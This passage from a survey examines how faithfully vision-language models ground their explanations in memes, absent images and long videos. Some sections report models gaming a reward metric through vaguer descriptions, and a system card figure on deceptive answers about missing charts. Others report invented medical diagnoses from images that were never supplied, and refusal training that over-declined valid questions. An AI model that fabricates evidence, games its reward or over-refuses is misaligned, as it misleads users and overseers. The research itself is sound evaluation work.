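The visual evidence score is the share of an explanation's visual claims that the picture supports. *FaithScore* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure, and Wang and colleagues follow it closely. A language model first removes the parts of the explanation that interpret the picture rather than describe it. It then splits the remaining description into atomic facts, each about one object, property or relationship. Finally, a vision-language model judges, yes or no, whether the picture supports each fact.

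One meme in Wang and colleagues' paper has two panels. The top panel shows a family tree, and the bottom one is a film still of Thanos, the villain of *Avengers: Infinity War*, raising his fist above the words "I am inevitable". A model wrote that the bottom panel comes from the video game series *Uncharted* and shows its hero, Nathan Drake, "played by Nolan North", holding a gun. One way to split the model's description is into seven claims. Three are correct, namely that there are two panels, that the top one contains a family tree and that the caption reads "I am inevitable". The claims about the game, the hero, the actor and the gun are wrong. The visual evidence score is therefore 3/7, or 43%.

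In another example, Wang and colleagues count "played by Chris Barrie" as an error because the picture carries no credits, although Barrie did play that character in the series *Red Dwarf*. Yet they accept Thanos's name as part of what a picture shows, even though recognising him also requires outside knowledge. A stricter or looser rule about which identifications a picture can support would change the score.

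The safety attribution score covers the part of the explanation about harm. Wang and colleagues calculate it only for explanations without visual errors, so it would leave out the one above. Suppose instead that the model had described both panels correctly. The dataset supplies the right verdict and, for a harmful meme, a further label such as the kind of target. Three errors are then possible:

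- Over-flagging: the dataset labels the meme harmless, but the model calls it harmful and names a harm, for example that it mocks soldiers' families.
- Under-flagging: the dataset labels the meme harmful, but the model calls it harmless and names no harm.
- Mis-attribution: the model correctly calls the meme harmful but names the wrong target, for example one person when the label is a community.

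Each error has a rate, which is its share of the relevant memes, and the score is

safety attribution score = 1 − (over-flagging + under-flagging + mis-attribution) / 3

On PrideMM, a dataset of memes about the LGBTQ+ Pride movement, the model Qwen3-32B-VL had rates of 6.2%, 9.0% and 33.0%, which gives a score of 83.9%. Because the score is based on an average, it doesn't show how much the rates differ. The model misjudged the meme's stance, the label PrideMM supplies, in a third of the cases where it correctly called a meme harmful.

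### Better verdicts without better descriptions

Besides PrideMM, Wang and colleagues used three datasets of memes, Harm-C (about COVID-19), Harm-P (about US politics) and MAMI (about misogyny). They tested five underlying vision-language models, all from Alibaba's Qwen family: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, Qwen3-8B-VL, Qwen3-32B-VL and Qwen3.5-27B. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters.

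They compared eight methods with a plain prompt that asks the model to describe the meme, reason about it and give a verdict. Three of the methods add work with text. U-CoT+ turns the meme into a written description and reasons from that, MIND stages a debate guided by rules from similar memes, and ALARM derives cues from memes that are easy to classify. The other five (Visual CoT, DyFo, ZoomEye, DeepEyes and Thyme) let the model inspect the picture again, usually by cropping or zooming. Not every method ran on every backbone. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Harm-C, in per cent:

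| Method | Correct verdicts | Visual evidence score | Safety attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 66.4 | 73.3 | 80.7 |
| U-CoT+ | 72.0 | 63.9 | 84.8 |
| MIND | 68.4 | 68.3 | 75.0 |
| ALARM | 66.4 | 73.0 | 75.2 |
| Visual CoT | 70.3 | 74.5 | 76.0 |
| DyFo | 67.8 | 71.2 | 80.6 |
| ZoomEye | 61.3 | 70.3 | 80.5 |
| Thyme | 78.9 | 71.4 | 79.9 |

U-CoT+ gave more correct verdicts than the plain prompt, but its visual evidence score was more than nine points lower. Across all four datasets, accuracy with this backbone rose in 22 of 28 comparisons with the plain prompt, and the visual evidence score fell in 19 of those 22. Many of the falls are too small to mean much individually, but the score should have risen far more often if the methods had improved the verdicts by improving the model's visual perception.

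U-CoT+ may do badly because it reasons from its own written description, so a mistake there carries over into the explanation. The amount of detail could also matter. Jing and colleagues found that one model's score dropped from 0.90 for answers mentioning one object to 0.66 for answers mentioning ten. A method that encourages longer descriptions can therefore score lower even if the model's image recognition is no worse.

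Larger models did not reliably describe memes better. With the plain prompt, the 32B version of Qwen2.5-VL had a lower visual evidence score than the 7B version on all four datasets, by 0.8 to 4.2 points. The larger Qwen3 model scored higher than the smaller one on all four, by 2.2 to 4.1 points. Qwen3.5-27B, the newest of the five models, scored below both Qwen3 models on every dataset. Size did seem to help with attribution, as the larger model of each pair had the higher safety attribution score on every dataset, by up to 13.5 points.

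Models made fewer mistakes about which objects were present than about attributes and relations. Wang and colleagues treated only colours and counts as attributes, and grouped all other properties with the objects. Mistakes about relations can be especially damaging in a safety verdict, because the target often depends on who is doing what to whom.

The models seldom made good use of zooming in, which should help with such details. DyFo lets the model decide when to crop or rotate the picture or read its text. On the three datasets with tool-use figures, Qwen2.5-VL-7B used a tool on 21% to 28% of memes, Qwen3-32B-VL on 51% to 66%, and Qwen3.5-27B on only 2% to 13%. Many of the crops kept nearly the whole picture. Wang and colleagues generously count a zoom as focused if the crop covers less than 85% of the image, but even Qwen3-32B-VL made a focused zoom on at most 41% of memes. That model's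 visual evidence score was lower with DyFo than with the plain prompt on all four datasets.

### Rewarding grounded explanations

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to use the tools only when they help. Their method, TCG-RL, is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes eight responses to each meme, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. Part of the reward is for the right format, part for a correct verdict and part for the visual evidence score. The new part compares each response with an attempt made without tools:

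1. Before training, the original model explains every meme without any tools, and the researchers store the visual evidence score of each explanation.
2. During training, the model explains the same meme again, this time with the option to crop, resize or rotate the picture.
3. If the new score beats the stored one by more than a small margin, the response earns a fixed bonus. If it falls short by more than the margin, the response incurs an equal penalty. Within the margin, nothing changes.

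The visual evidence score rose sharply, and the comparison accounted for much of the gain:

| Visual evidence score (%) | Harm-C | Harm-P | MAMI | PrideMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, no training | 73.3 | 76.4 | 81.4 | 75.7 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 71.2 | 74.8 | 79.9 | 75.6 |
| TCG-RL without the comparison | 81.9 | 88.1 | 90.0 | 86.7 |
| Full TCG-RL | 94.5 | 97.0 | 97.8 | 95.8 |

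The trained model's verdicts were about as accurate as Thyme's. It was right on 78.0% of the Harm-C memes, compared with 78.9% for Thyme, and on 76.8% of the PrideMM memes, compared with 74.6%. The safety attribution score improved unevenly over the plain prompt, rising by 10.1 points on MAMI but by only 0.2 on Harm-P.

The near-perfect visual scores may overstate how well the model sees, because the same score served as the reward in training. A model can raise it by seeing better, but also by mentioning less or using vaguer words. One Harm-C meme presents a bottle of bleach as medicine for the virus. Thyme described the bottle as "a container of cough drops" and called the meme harmless. The model trained with TCG-RL correctly called it harmful, but its explanation mentions only "a product". That description is almost certain to be accurate, but it omits what a moderator would most want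 to know, which is that the product is bleach.

Jing and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in FaithScore, which does not penalise a model for stating fewer facts, and suggest reporting the average text length along with the score. Wang and colleagues describe their trained model's explanations as more concise, so some of the gain may come from brevity. The bonus does not prevent this, because its formula has no term for tool use, so a short, cautious response without any zooming can also earn it. Rewards of this kind also don't measure causal faithfulness, which can fall while groundedness rises, as Lee and colleagues found.

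### How far to trust the two scores

The checker is a vision model and can misread a picture. When Jing and colleagues compared several checkers with human labels, the best one, LLaVA-1.5, judged about 85% of the atomic facts correctly. If it made mistakes equally often on true and false facts, a perfectly grounded explanation would score only about 85%. The whole procedure had a correlation of 0.48 with human ratings, which was much better than the 0.20 of the best older measure but still far too low for the procedure to replace human judgment.

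Wang and colleagues used a newer checker, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, which is probably more accurate. But it appears to be the same model as Qwen3-32B-VL, one of the five backbones. With the plain prompt, that backbone had the highest visual evidence score on three of the four datasets. It may have read the images most accurately, or the checker may have accepted its errors because it misread the images in the same way. In one published example, the image was too blurred for Wang and colleagues to read the subtitles word for word, so they relied on the checker's verdict that the model had misquoted the subtitles.

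Discarding interpretation also means that the checker tests "the man is holding a bottle" but skips "the caption trivialises a serious illness", which is the actual reason for the verdict. The safety attribution score fills only part of this gap, because it ignores every explanation that contains a visual error. The sorting is also imperfect. ChatGPT did this step for Jing and colleagues and put 91% of the sentence parts in the right group.

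The attribution judge, a language model that reads the explanation without seeing the picture, also follows instructions that are narrower than the definitions. It counts over-flagging only if no reasonable reader could accept the harmful interpretation, and under-flagging only if the explanation mentions something clearly harmful and then explains it away. If a guard overlooks a slur altogether, the judge does not count that as under-flagging. Wang and colleagues conclude that models are more likely to invent harm than to overlook it, but their measurements cannot establish this because they did not count overlooked harm.

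### Checking the reasoning one sentence at a time

A model that reasons at length before answering mixes observations with deductions, and an early misreading of the picture can affect later steps. Uppaal and colleagues therefore check such reasoning sentence by sentence. A judge model first writes its own description of the picture. It then labels each sentence as perception or reasoning, and marks each perception sentence as faithful or unfaithful to the picture. The unfaithful perception rate is the share of perception sentences marked unfaithful.

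In one example, a model must decide which of two drawings of a solution shows more dissolved particles. It writes four sentences: a plan, a count for each drawing and a conclusion. The annotation marks one count unfaithful, so the rate is 50%. The conclusion depends on both counts, but the judge does not check it because it is a reasoning sentence.

Two of the researchers annotated 300 responses to test the judges. The best judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, had an agreement of 0.93 with them on the number of perception sentences and 0.69 on the number of unfaithful ones, where 1 is perfect. Asking the judge to describe the picture first improved agreement slightly, while asking it to justify its labels reduced it. The comparison used only how many sentences of each kind each response had, so a judge that flagged a different sentence than the annotators did would still have counted as agreeing.

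Uppaal and colleagues also use this check to repair the reasoning as the model writes it, without any training. When a detector model finds an unfaithful sentence, the original model has up to three attempts to rewrite it, then continues from the corrected text. They tried this on four reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For one, ThinkLite-VL, the unfaithful perception rate on the HallusionBench test fell from 22.0% to 7.9%, and the share of correct answers rose from 55.3% to 64.3%.

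Repair did not always improve the answers. On another test, MMVP, repair cut OpenVLThinker's unfaithful perception rate from 11.8% to 2.3%, but accuracy fell from 50.7% to 47.7%. Of 5,532 sentences that needed rewriting, 2,217 (40%) still failed after three attempts, which suggests that the model often could not perceive the detail at all. Results also depended on which model detected the mistakes. ThinkLite-VL's rate on MMVP fell from 8.4% to 1.7% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the mistakes, but only to 6.5% when ThinkLite-VL had to find its own. Claude 4 Sonnet measured the results, and it may share some blind spots with Claude 3.7 Sonnet because the same company made both.

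### Scores for readers who cannot see the picture

Some readers, such as blind people who ask an assistant about a photo, can't check an explanation against the picture. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) introduces two scores to show to these readers. One of them, visual fidelity, is similar to the visual evidence score. A language model turns the details in the explanation into yes-or-no questions, GPT-4o answers them from the picture, and the score is the share of "yes" answers.

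Contrastiveness measures whether the explanation rules out the other possible answers. The method hides every mention of the answer options in the explanation, then uses an entailment model to estimate how strongly the remaining text supports each option. The score is the chosen option's support divided by the total support for all options. In one example, a model answers that a photo was taken at noon, when the correct answer is "afternoon". Its explanation mentions the light, the shadows and a clock, but not the time on the clock. The text supports "noon" at 0.98 and "afternoon" at 0.72, with almost no support for "morning" or "dawn", so contrastiveness is about 0.57. The score can catch an omission that checking the stated details would miss, but it needs a list of alternative answers.

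He and colleagues tested explanations by LLaVA-v1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4o. Three experts reviewed 210 of the verification questions and judged 95% of GPT-4o's answers correct. Agreement about whole explanations was lower. Two experts each rated 100 explanations for visual fidelity. They agreed with each other at a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, but with the automatic score at only 0.51 and 0.49. This is probably partly because the experts had to fail an explanation with even one wrong detail, while the automatic score passed it if at least half the details were right. For contrastiveness, the experts agreed with each other at only 0.46, so it may be hard to judge.

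The scores helped readers. In a study with 30 participants per condition, people saw a question, a model's answer and its explanation, but not the picture, and half the answers were wrong. With the explanation alone, participants accepted 60.7% of the wrong answers. When they also saw the product of the two scores, this fell to 45.3%, and the share of correct judgments rose from 59.1% to 70.2%. A random number in place of the score also reduced acceptance of wrong answers, to 50.7%, so much of the added caution may come from seeing any confidence figure. But the random number barely changed the share of correct judgments, which was 59.9%.

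### How well leading models see

Most of the models in these studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so newer ones might make fewer visual errors. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. An AI judge sorted all wrong answers by cause and attributed 73% to visual perception. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31%, and miscounted objects 23%. These errors are close to the relations and counts that the meme models had trouble with.

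Kelly and colleagues also measured how often a model answers all four versions of a question correctly on each of four tries. On the vision questions, the rate was 90.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 69.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 62.4% for Claude Fable 5.2. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high improved its vision result only from 66.8% to 69.9%, while its result on mathematical and symbolic tasks rose from 55.1% to 97.5%. The researchers had picked questions that at least one earlier model got wrong, so error rates on ordinary pictures are probably lower. However, they scored answers rather than explanations, and an explanation can make many visual claims, so even rare errors add up.

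A checker from a different company may not catch these errors, because models tend to fail in similar ways. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributes 53% of 8,573 failures by 24 models to visual perception. On tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of the failing models failed for the same reason. Kelly and colleagues also found that 15 of 18 models got the same version wrong in one group of four spatial questions, while the models rarely missed the other three.

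## Explanations of images that were never supplied

One way to test explanations of images is to leave the image out, so that no one has to check the answer against it by eye. If a user asks what a chest X-ray shows but attaches no X-ray, every visual detail in the answer is unsupported. A grounded answer would point out that the image is missing. In *Mirage*, a Stanford study from March 2026, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues ran this test on leading commercial models, which usually described the absent image instead.

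Asadi and colleagues use the term "mirage" for a model's explanation of an image that was never supplied. They distinguish this from ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds false details when describing an image it did receive.

### The missing-input test

The Phantom-0 benchmark has 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories, including brain scans, bird photographs, licence plates and circuit diagrams. Each model received the questions as text, with no images or further instructions. GPT-5 judged whether each answer mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of answers that did neither.

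The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details of the missing images over 60% of the time on average. When Asadi and colleagues added a common evaluation instruction to base statements "on the visual evidence in the data", most models' rates rose to between 90% and 100%. The instruction seems meant to encourage care, but it also implies that an image is present. The models detected missing images more often in the companies' chat apps than through their programming interfaces, until the researchers added the line "Number of attachments: 1".

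The invented details could be very specific. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each citing textbook features of that tissue. Gemini-3-Pro gave a Texas licence plate number as "BYR 3342" and the size of a crowd as exactly 98 people.

The mirage rate is approximate because the judge is not instructed to check whether an answer describes an image. It therefore counts confident answers from general knowledge as mirages and excludes invented descriptions that contain one expression of doubt.

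OpenAI had already run a similar test with CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that when the charts were missing, OpenAI's older model o3 gave deceptive answers to 87% of the questions, while GPT-5 with reasoning did so for 9%. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on impossible tasks, including questions about missing images, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do them.

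Later versions did worse. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a rate of 34% for GPT-5.1 and 89% for GPT-5.2 when prompts set strict output rules such as "Only output an integer". OpenAI says GPT-5.2 put following the rules ahead of declining to answer. That explains only part of the increase, because GPT-5.2's rate was still 54% with looser rules, against 34% for GPT-5.1.

### Invented diagnoses

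Asadi and colleagues tested what models invent in medicine by asking Gemini-3-Pro to describe an image and give a final diagnosis. The prompt falsely stated that an image was attached. They repeated this 200 times for each of five kinds of image: a skin mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide.

"Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common single results, but diseases taken together were more common. These diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. So if a photo of a harmless mole fails to upload, the user could receive a cancer diagnosis, supported by a description of the mole.

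Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, suggest that the model imagines the image that its training data makes most likely for the question. Medical images often end up in training data because they show something noteworthy, so the imagined image tends to show disease. The prompt's wording could also contribute, since asking for a "final diagnosis" suggests that there is something to diagnose.

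### The mirage score

The mirage rate measures how often a model invents an image. The mirage score measures how much of a model's success on a benchmark survives without the images:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

GPT-5.1 correctly answered 829 of the 1,730 questions (47.9%) in MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions, when the images were left out. It scored 76.0% with the images, so its mirage score, the ratio of the first score to the second, was 63%.

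Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks. The models' average scores were between 70% and 80%. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end.

These figures overstate the problem because some correct answers are lucky guesses. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that when a question has few options, a model can still answer correctly by chance after the image is removed. On a yes-or-no benchmark such as VQA-RAD, which covers radiology, random guessing gives 50% accuracy. A model that scores 80% with the images would have a mirage score of 62.5% even if the questions contained no clues.

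Asadi and colleagues also state that accuracy without images was always larger than the gain from adding them, but their own counts include exceptions. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, Gemini-3-Pro answered 32% of questions correctly without images (335 of 1,042) and 68.8% with them, a gain of about 37 points.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model that cannot process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it outperformed all the leading vision-language models they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, a result that luck cannot explain.

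The model learned from 100,000 examples which answers usually go with which wording, and the benchmark rewarded that knowledge, so its result does not show that it is a better radiologist. The model also wrote visual reasons for its answers, which Asadi and colleagues describe as comparable to the benchmark's reference explanations and sometimes indistinguishable from them. Those reasons could not have come from an X-ray, because the model was given none. A correct answer with a convincing description is therefore weak evidence that a model used an image.

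### Guessing and assuming

Benchmark designers often look for questions that can be answered without their images by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this "guess-mode" with "mirage-mode", in which the prompt refers to an image that is not included. For guess-mode, they added two sentences to the prompt, saying that the image had been removed and asking for a best guess with a reason.

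GPT-5.1 did worse in guess-mode than in mirage-mode on all three benchmarks in the comparison. Mirage-mode was more accurate in 23 of the 30 subject categories in MMMU-Pro, guess-mode was more accurate in five, and they tied in two. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model relies on obvious clues in the question when it treats its answer as a guess, but also draws on subtler patterns in the benchmark when it answers as if an image exists. Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images rose on two benchmarks when the prompt named the dataset, which fits the idea that such patterns help.

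The evidence that the model works in two separate ways is indirect, as Asadi and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison covers one model, and the guessing prompt also asks for a written reason, so it changes more than the model's belief about the image. Even if the explanation is wrong, a designer who removes only the questions that a model can guess will leave in others that it can answer without seeing the image.

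### Removing the affected questions

B-Clean, the procedure that Asadi and colleagues propose, uses mirage-mode to filter an existing benchmark:

1. Every model in the comparison answers all the questions without images.
2. The researchers remove each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. Optionally, they train a text-only model on the benchmark's training data and the removed questions, and remove whatever else it can answer.
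4. The models answer the remaining questions with the images.

With three models and without the optional step, B-Clean kept 428 of 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro, 514 of 2,000 in the medical benchmark MedXpertQA-MM, and 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA. Lucky guesses may account for much of this loss. MicroVQA questions have up to five options. If three models picked among five at random, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions. B-Clean would remove all of those, compared with the 77% of MicroVQA questions it actually removed.

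The remaining questions are also unusually hard. GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random choice among five options. One possible reason is that the filter keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer, and the model still follows the wording when it has the image.

Asadi and colleagues therefore use the cleaned scores only to compare the models that took part in the filtering. Even among these models, small differences mean little. GPT-5.1 led Gemini-2.5-Pro by 76.0% to 68.0% on the full MMMU-Pro. On the cleaned version it trailed by 67.1% to 68.2%, a gap of about five questions.

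### What happens when the image is present

A model that invents evidence when the image is missing may still use the image when it has one. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim otherwise, and GPT-5.1 scored 28 points higher on MMMU-Pro with the images, which shows that they helped. Giving the same answer with and without the image doesn't prove that a model ignored it, because the model could have read the answer from the image even if it could also have guessed it.

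How much a model needs the image depends heavily on the questions. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open-weight models answered 40% to 69% of the basic questions correctly with the image and 5% to 9% without it. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), average accuracy on ordinary questions stayed above 95% when random noise replaced the images, because the answers followed from which things usually occur together.

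More direct evidence comes from interfering with the model while it answers. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, cut off a model's access to the image partway through its answer. Accuracy fell if the model had not yet stated the detail in question. When they replaced the internal states that held the image with those from an altered image, answers shifted toward the altered content, which shows that the image was influencing the answer.

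That influence can be too weak to stop models from making things up. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports a test that replaced the object a question asked about with a different one, so the right answer was always "no". Six models still answered "yes" 27% to 63% of the time. When models had no image but could answer "unknown", six of seven never did, and the seventh did 11% of the time.

### Searching the model's internal states

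An answer that ignores the supplied image can look exactly like one that uses it. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for a difference in the model's activations by training probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of an answer from those activations.

Training a probe requires labelled examples, but nobody can observe directly whether a model used the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues therefore inferred the labels by running each question with and without its image. They labelled the answer given with the image "mirage-like" if the two answers agreed and used very similar words. They labelled it "non-mirage-like" if the model said it could not answer or was unsure when it had no image. They discarded the remaining cases, such as two confident but different answers.

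They also had GPT-4o-mini rephrase every question four times. Sometimes one wording produced a mirage-like answer and another did not, even though the image and the meaning were the same. A probe trained on such pairs can less easily succeed by recognising the topic. As a further check, they trained a classifier on only the words of the answers.

These are the results for the larger of their two main models, Qwen3-32B-VL, on test sets where guessing would give 50%:

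| Correct labels (%) | VQA-RAD | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words of the answer | 59.1 | 54.8 | 45.5 |
| Activations with the image | 72.0 | 57.8 | 57.2 |
| Activations with the image minus activations without it | 96.0 | 79.4 | 76.2 |

The probe on activations with the image beat the word classifier, though by only three points on MMMU-Pro. The result in the third row is more impressive but harder to interpret, because the activations come from the model processing the whole conversation, including its own answer, and the "mirage-like" label requires the two answers to be nearly the same. Similar text produces similar activations, so this probe's accuracy may partly reflect the rule used to assign the labels.

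Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that there are two kinds of mirage. With a "textual bias", the model answers from the wording and ignores the visual information. With a "spurious image", it builds false visual content internally and answers from that. To measure how much the wording helps, they define the Prior Harnessing Index:

PHI = log *P*(correct answer | question) − log *P*(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

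A positive index means that the question alone makes the correct answer more likely. For Ovis2.5-2B, their smaller model, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. The VQA-RAD questions, which are about radiology, gave the model no such help, yet it still produced mirage-like answers to them, so Ben-Levi and colleagues suspect that spurious images were involved. The index measures only how much the text helps, so the spurious images are an inference.

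Ben-Levi and colleagues call this division a hypothesis and describe their evidence as correlational. Testing it would require changing the activations and seeing whether the answers change. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance* does something similar using pairs of images with the same question but different correct counts. Swapping internal states between the two images affected the model's preference between the two answers, and the effect changed sharply in the late layers. This experiment tests whether visual information affects the answer, but not whether the model constructs a false image.

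### Retests and attempts at a cure

In October 2026, Ahmed and colleagues retested ten open-weight models with three kinds of invalid input: a blank image, a wrong image of the same type (such as a different X-ray) and a wrong image of another type. The models answered as though the image supported the question in 45% to 88% of cases. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the rate fell with model size, from 45% at 7 billion parameters to 39% at 32 billion and 28% at 72 billion. The true rates are probably lower, because human annotators confirmed only about 60% of the answers that the automatic judge flagged as mirages. None of these retests covers the leading commercial models of late 2026.

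Ahmed and colleagues trace the fault to ordinary training. They prove that a model can ignore every image and still come close to the lowest possible training loss. The gap is

*I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*) = *H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*)

where *H* is the remaining uncertainty about the answer *A*, given the question *Q* alone or together with the image *V*. Suppose that the answer to a certain kind of question is "yes" 90% of the time, and that the image always settles it. Ignoring the image then costs only 0.47 bits per question, compared with 1 bit if "yes" and "no" were equally common. Ordinary training also contains no missing or mismatched images, so nothing teaches the model to decline. Further training on matching images alone raised the mirage rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 45% to 96%.

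Their remedy first trains the component that links images to text so that it can distinguish a question's correct image from wrong ones. It then trains the model to answer each question when given the correct image and to refuse when given any of the three kinds of invalid input. This reduced the mirage rate to between 3% and 18%. Blank images caused almost no errors after training, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B still treated 24% of the wrong images of the same type as valid. It also failed to answer 15% of questions about valid images, up from 3% before training. In one training run of another model, InternVL3-8B, that figure reached 44%.

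Another approach, described in *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), is to check the input before the model answers, using a detector that lets a question through only if the image relates to it. The paper's "mirage rate" divides by all requests, including valid ones, so it is not comparable with the other rates. Three quarters of the test inputs are invalid, so a system that answers everything scores 75% on this measure but could score 100% on Ahmed and colleagues' measure.

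Ahmed and colleagues also tried the *Mirage Probes* code as a detector for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A detector can block answers but cannot improve the ones it lets through. With the detector, the mirage rate was 13% and accuracy on valid images was 39%, compared with 6% and 51% for a model trained only to refuse invalid inputs.

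## Explanations of long videos: finding the moment that supports the answer

An explanation of a video can describe a scene that is in the recording and still be wrong because the scene comes from the wrong moment. Suppose an inspector films the Harbour Street kitchen for 26 minutes. From 4:00 to 4:10, the refrigerator's display reads 9 °C. A cook then turns a dial, and at 21:00 the display reads 3 °C. Someone asks a model how cold the refrigerator was when the inspector first checked it, and the model answers, "3 °C, as the display shows." The 3 °C reading doesn't support this answer because it appears 17 minutes after the first check, when the display read 9 °C.

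A video supports a claim only if the claim holds during the period it describes, which for many claims is a few seconds. A claim about order, such as that the cook washed her hands before touching the chicken, depends on two moments, and a claim that nobody washed their hands depends on the whole video.

Models make this kind of mistake even when they answer correctly. *SER* (2026), a paper on training video models to cite evidence, describes a model that correctly answered that an adult was leaning on a chair but cited the wrong moment. The same model also named the food a character eats in a car, but gave nearly the whole clip as the time of the meal.

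### Claims about the video and claims about the world

Finding the right moment in a video is enough to check only some claims. In *INFACT*, Yang, Min and colleagues (2026) test groundedness, which they call "faithfulness", separately from factuality, or truth about the world. In the kitchen video, a checker can confirm that "the display reads 9 °C" is grounded by looking at the display, but "9 °C is too warm for raw chicken" is a matter of factuality, because no frame shows what temperature is safe.

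The benchmark has 9,800 questions, each about a different video. Some of the factuality questions use instructional videos with the steps in the wrong order, and others use generated videos in which objects break the laws of physics. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the 14 models tested, answered 78% of the faithfulness questions and 75% of the factuality questions correctly.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether models use the order of events. They took questions that depend on order, shuffled or reversed the frames, and counted how often a model changed an answer that was correct for the original video. Gemini 3 Flash did so for 54% of the faithfulness questions and 72% of the factuality questions. Eight of the twelve open-weight models never changed a correct answer on the factuality questions.

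Those zeros are weaker evidence than they seem, because the factuality questions that depend on order ask only whether a procedure is correct or incorrect. A model that always gives the same answer would score exactly zero, and a video whose steps are already out of order will usually still be out of order after another shuffle. The models also saw only 16 frames per video. The faithfulness questions are a fairer test, and on those most open-weight models kept their original answer at least three quarters of the time.

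### Replacing one stage at a time

Many newer systems answer questions about a long video in three stages. They find the relevant moment, identify what it shows, and infer an answer from that. Video researchers call the first stage "temporal grounding", which is a search task and is different from groundedness. A wrong answer about the refrigerator could come from any stage. The system might pick 21:00 instead of 4:00, misread the 9 as a 3, or read it correctly and draw the wrong conclusion.

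Gong, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Beneath the Scores*, measured how much the early stages matter by overwriting them. They replaced the stretch of video a system would have found with a chosen one, left the rest of the system unchanged, and checked whether the answer improved. They later tested the watching stage in the same way by altering the frames. They did not overwrite the reasoning stage.

The questions came from *CG-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Its annotators watched videos of 10 to 80 minutes, wrote multiple-choice questions, and marked the "clue", the interval or intervals needed to answer each one. Each question has about seven options, so guessing gives an accuracy of 14.2%. People who watched the full videos scored 90.3%. Gong and colleagues used 2,522 of the questions, which cover 227 videos. The median video lasts 26 minutes and the median clue lasts 10 seconds, or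 0.64% of the video.

They tested three open-weight systems in a total of 60,008 runs. EVA is an agent that requests stretches of video to look at, VideoMind has separate components for searching and answering, and Video-R1 has no search stage. These are the shares of correct answers, in per cent, for each choice of video:

| What the system saw | EVA | VideoMind | Video-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The annotated clue | 46.6 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
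| The stretch it found itself | 34.1 | 35.9 | – |
| The whole video | 27.0 | 34.8 | 33.3 |
| A random stretch as long as the clue | 29.0 | 31.4 | 30.6 |
| A stretch of that length far from any clue | 27.2 | 30.6 | 30.7 |

Showing the correct moment instead of a random one raised accuracy by 17.6 points for EVA, 17.9 for VideoMind and 16.6 for Video-R1. The moments the systems found themselves raised it by only 5.0 points for EVA and 4.5 for VideoMind, roughly a quarter of that gain. VideoMind was almost as accurate when shown the whole video, so its search barely helped.

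Accuracy on random stretches was still about 30%, twice the rate of guessing. The wording of the questions probably explains little of this, because Chen and colleagues had removed questions that GPT-4 could answer from text alone, and GPT-4o scored only 16.8% without frames. A random stretch often shows the same people and rooms as the clue, which may be enough to rule out some options. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a system found the right moment.

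In the table from Gong and colleagues, all three systems got more than half the questions wrong even when they were looking at the right moment. Search is a large and fixable problem, but most of the gap between these systems and human accuracy comes from the stages after search. The table therefore doesn't support Gong and colleagues' stronger conclusion that search is the dominant source of error.

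Other studies also find many errors after a successful search. *Temporal Tree of Thought* (2026) sorted 815 wrong answers about videos that averaged over an hour, and the system had retrieved relevant segments for 57.1% of them. In *EgoSPARK* (2026), a test of causal questions about first-person video, giving models human-verified key events raised accuracy by only 2.7 points for one model and 3.6 for another.

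### Missing frames and wrong frames

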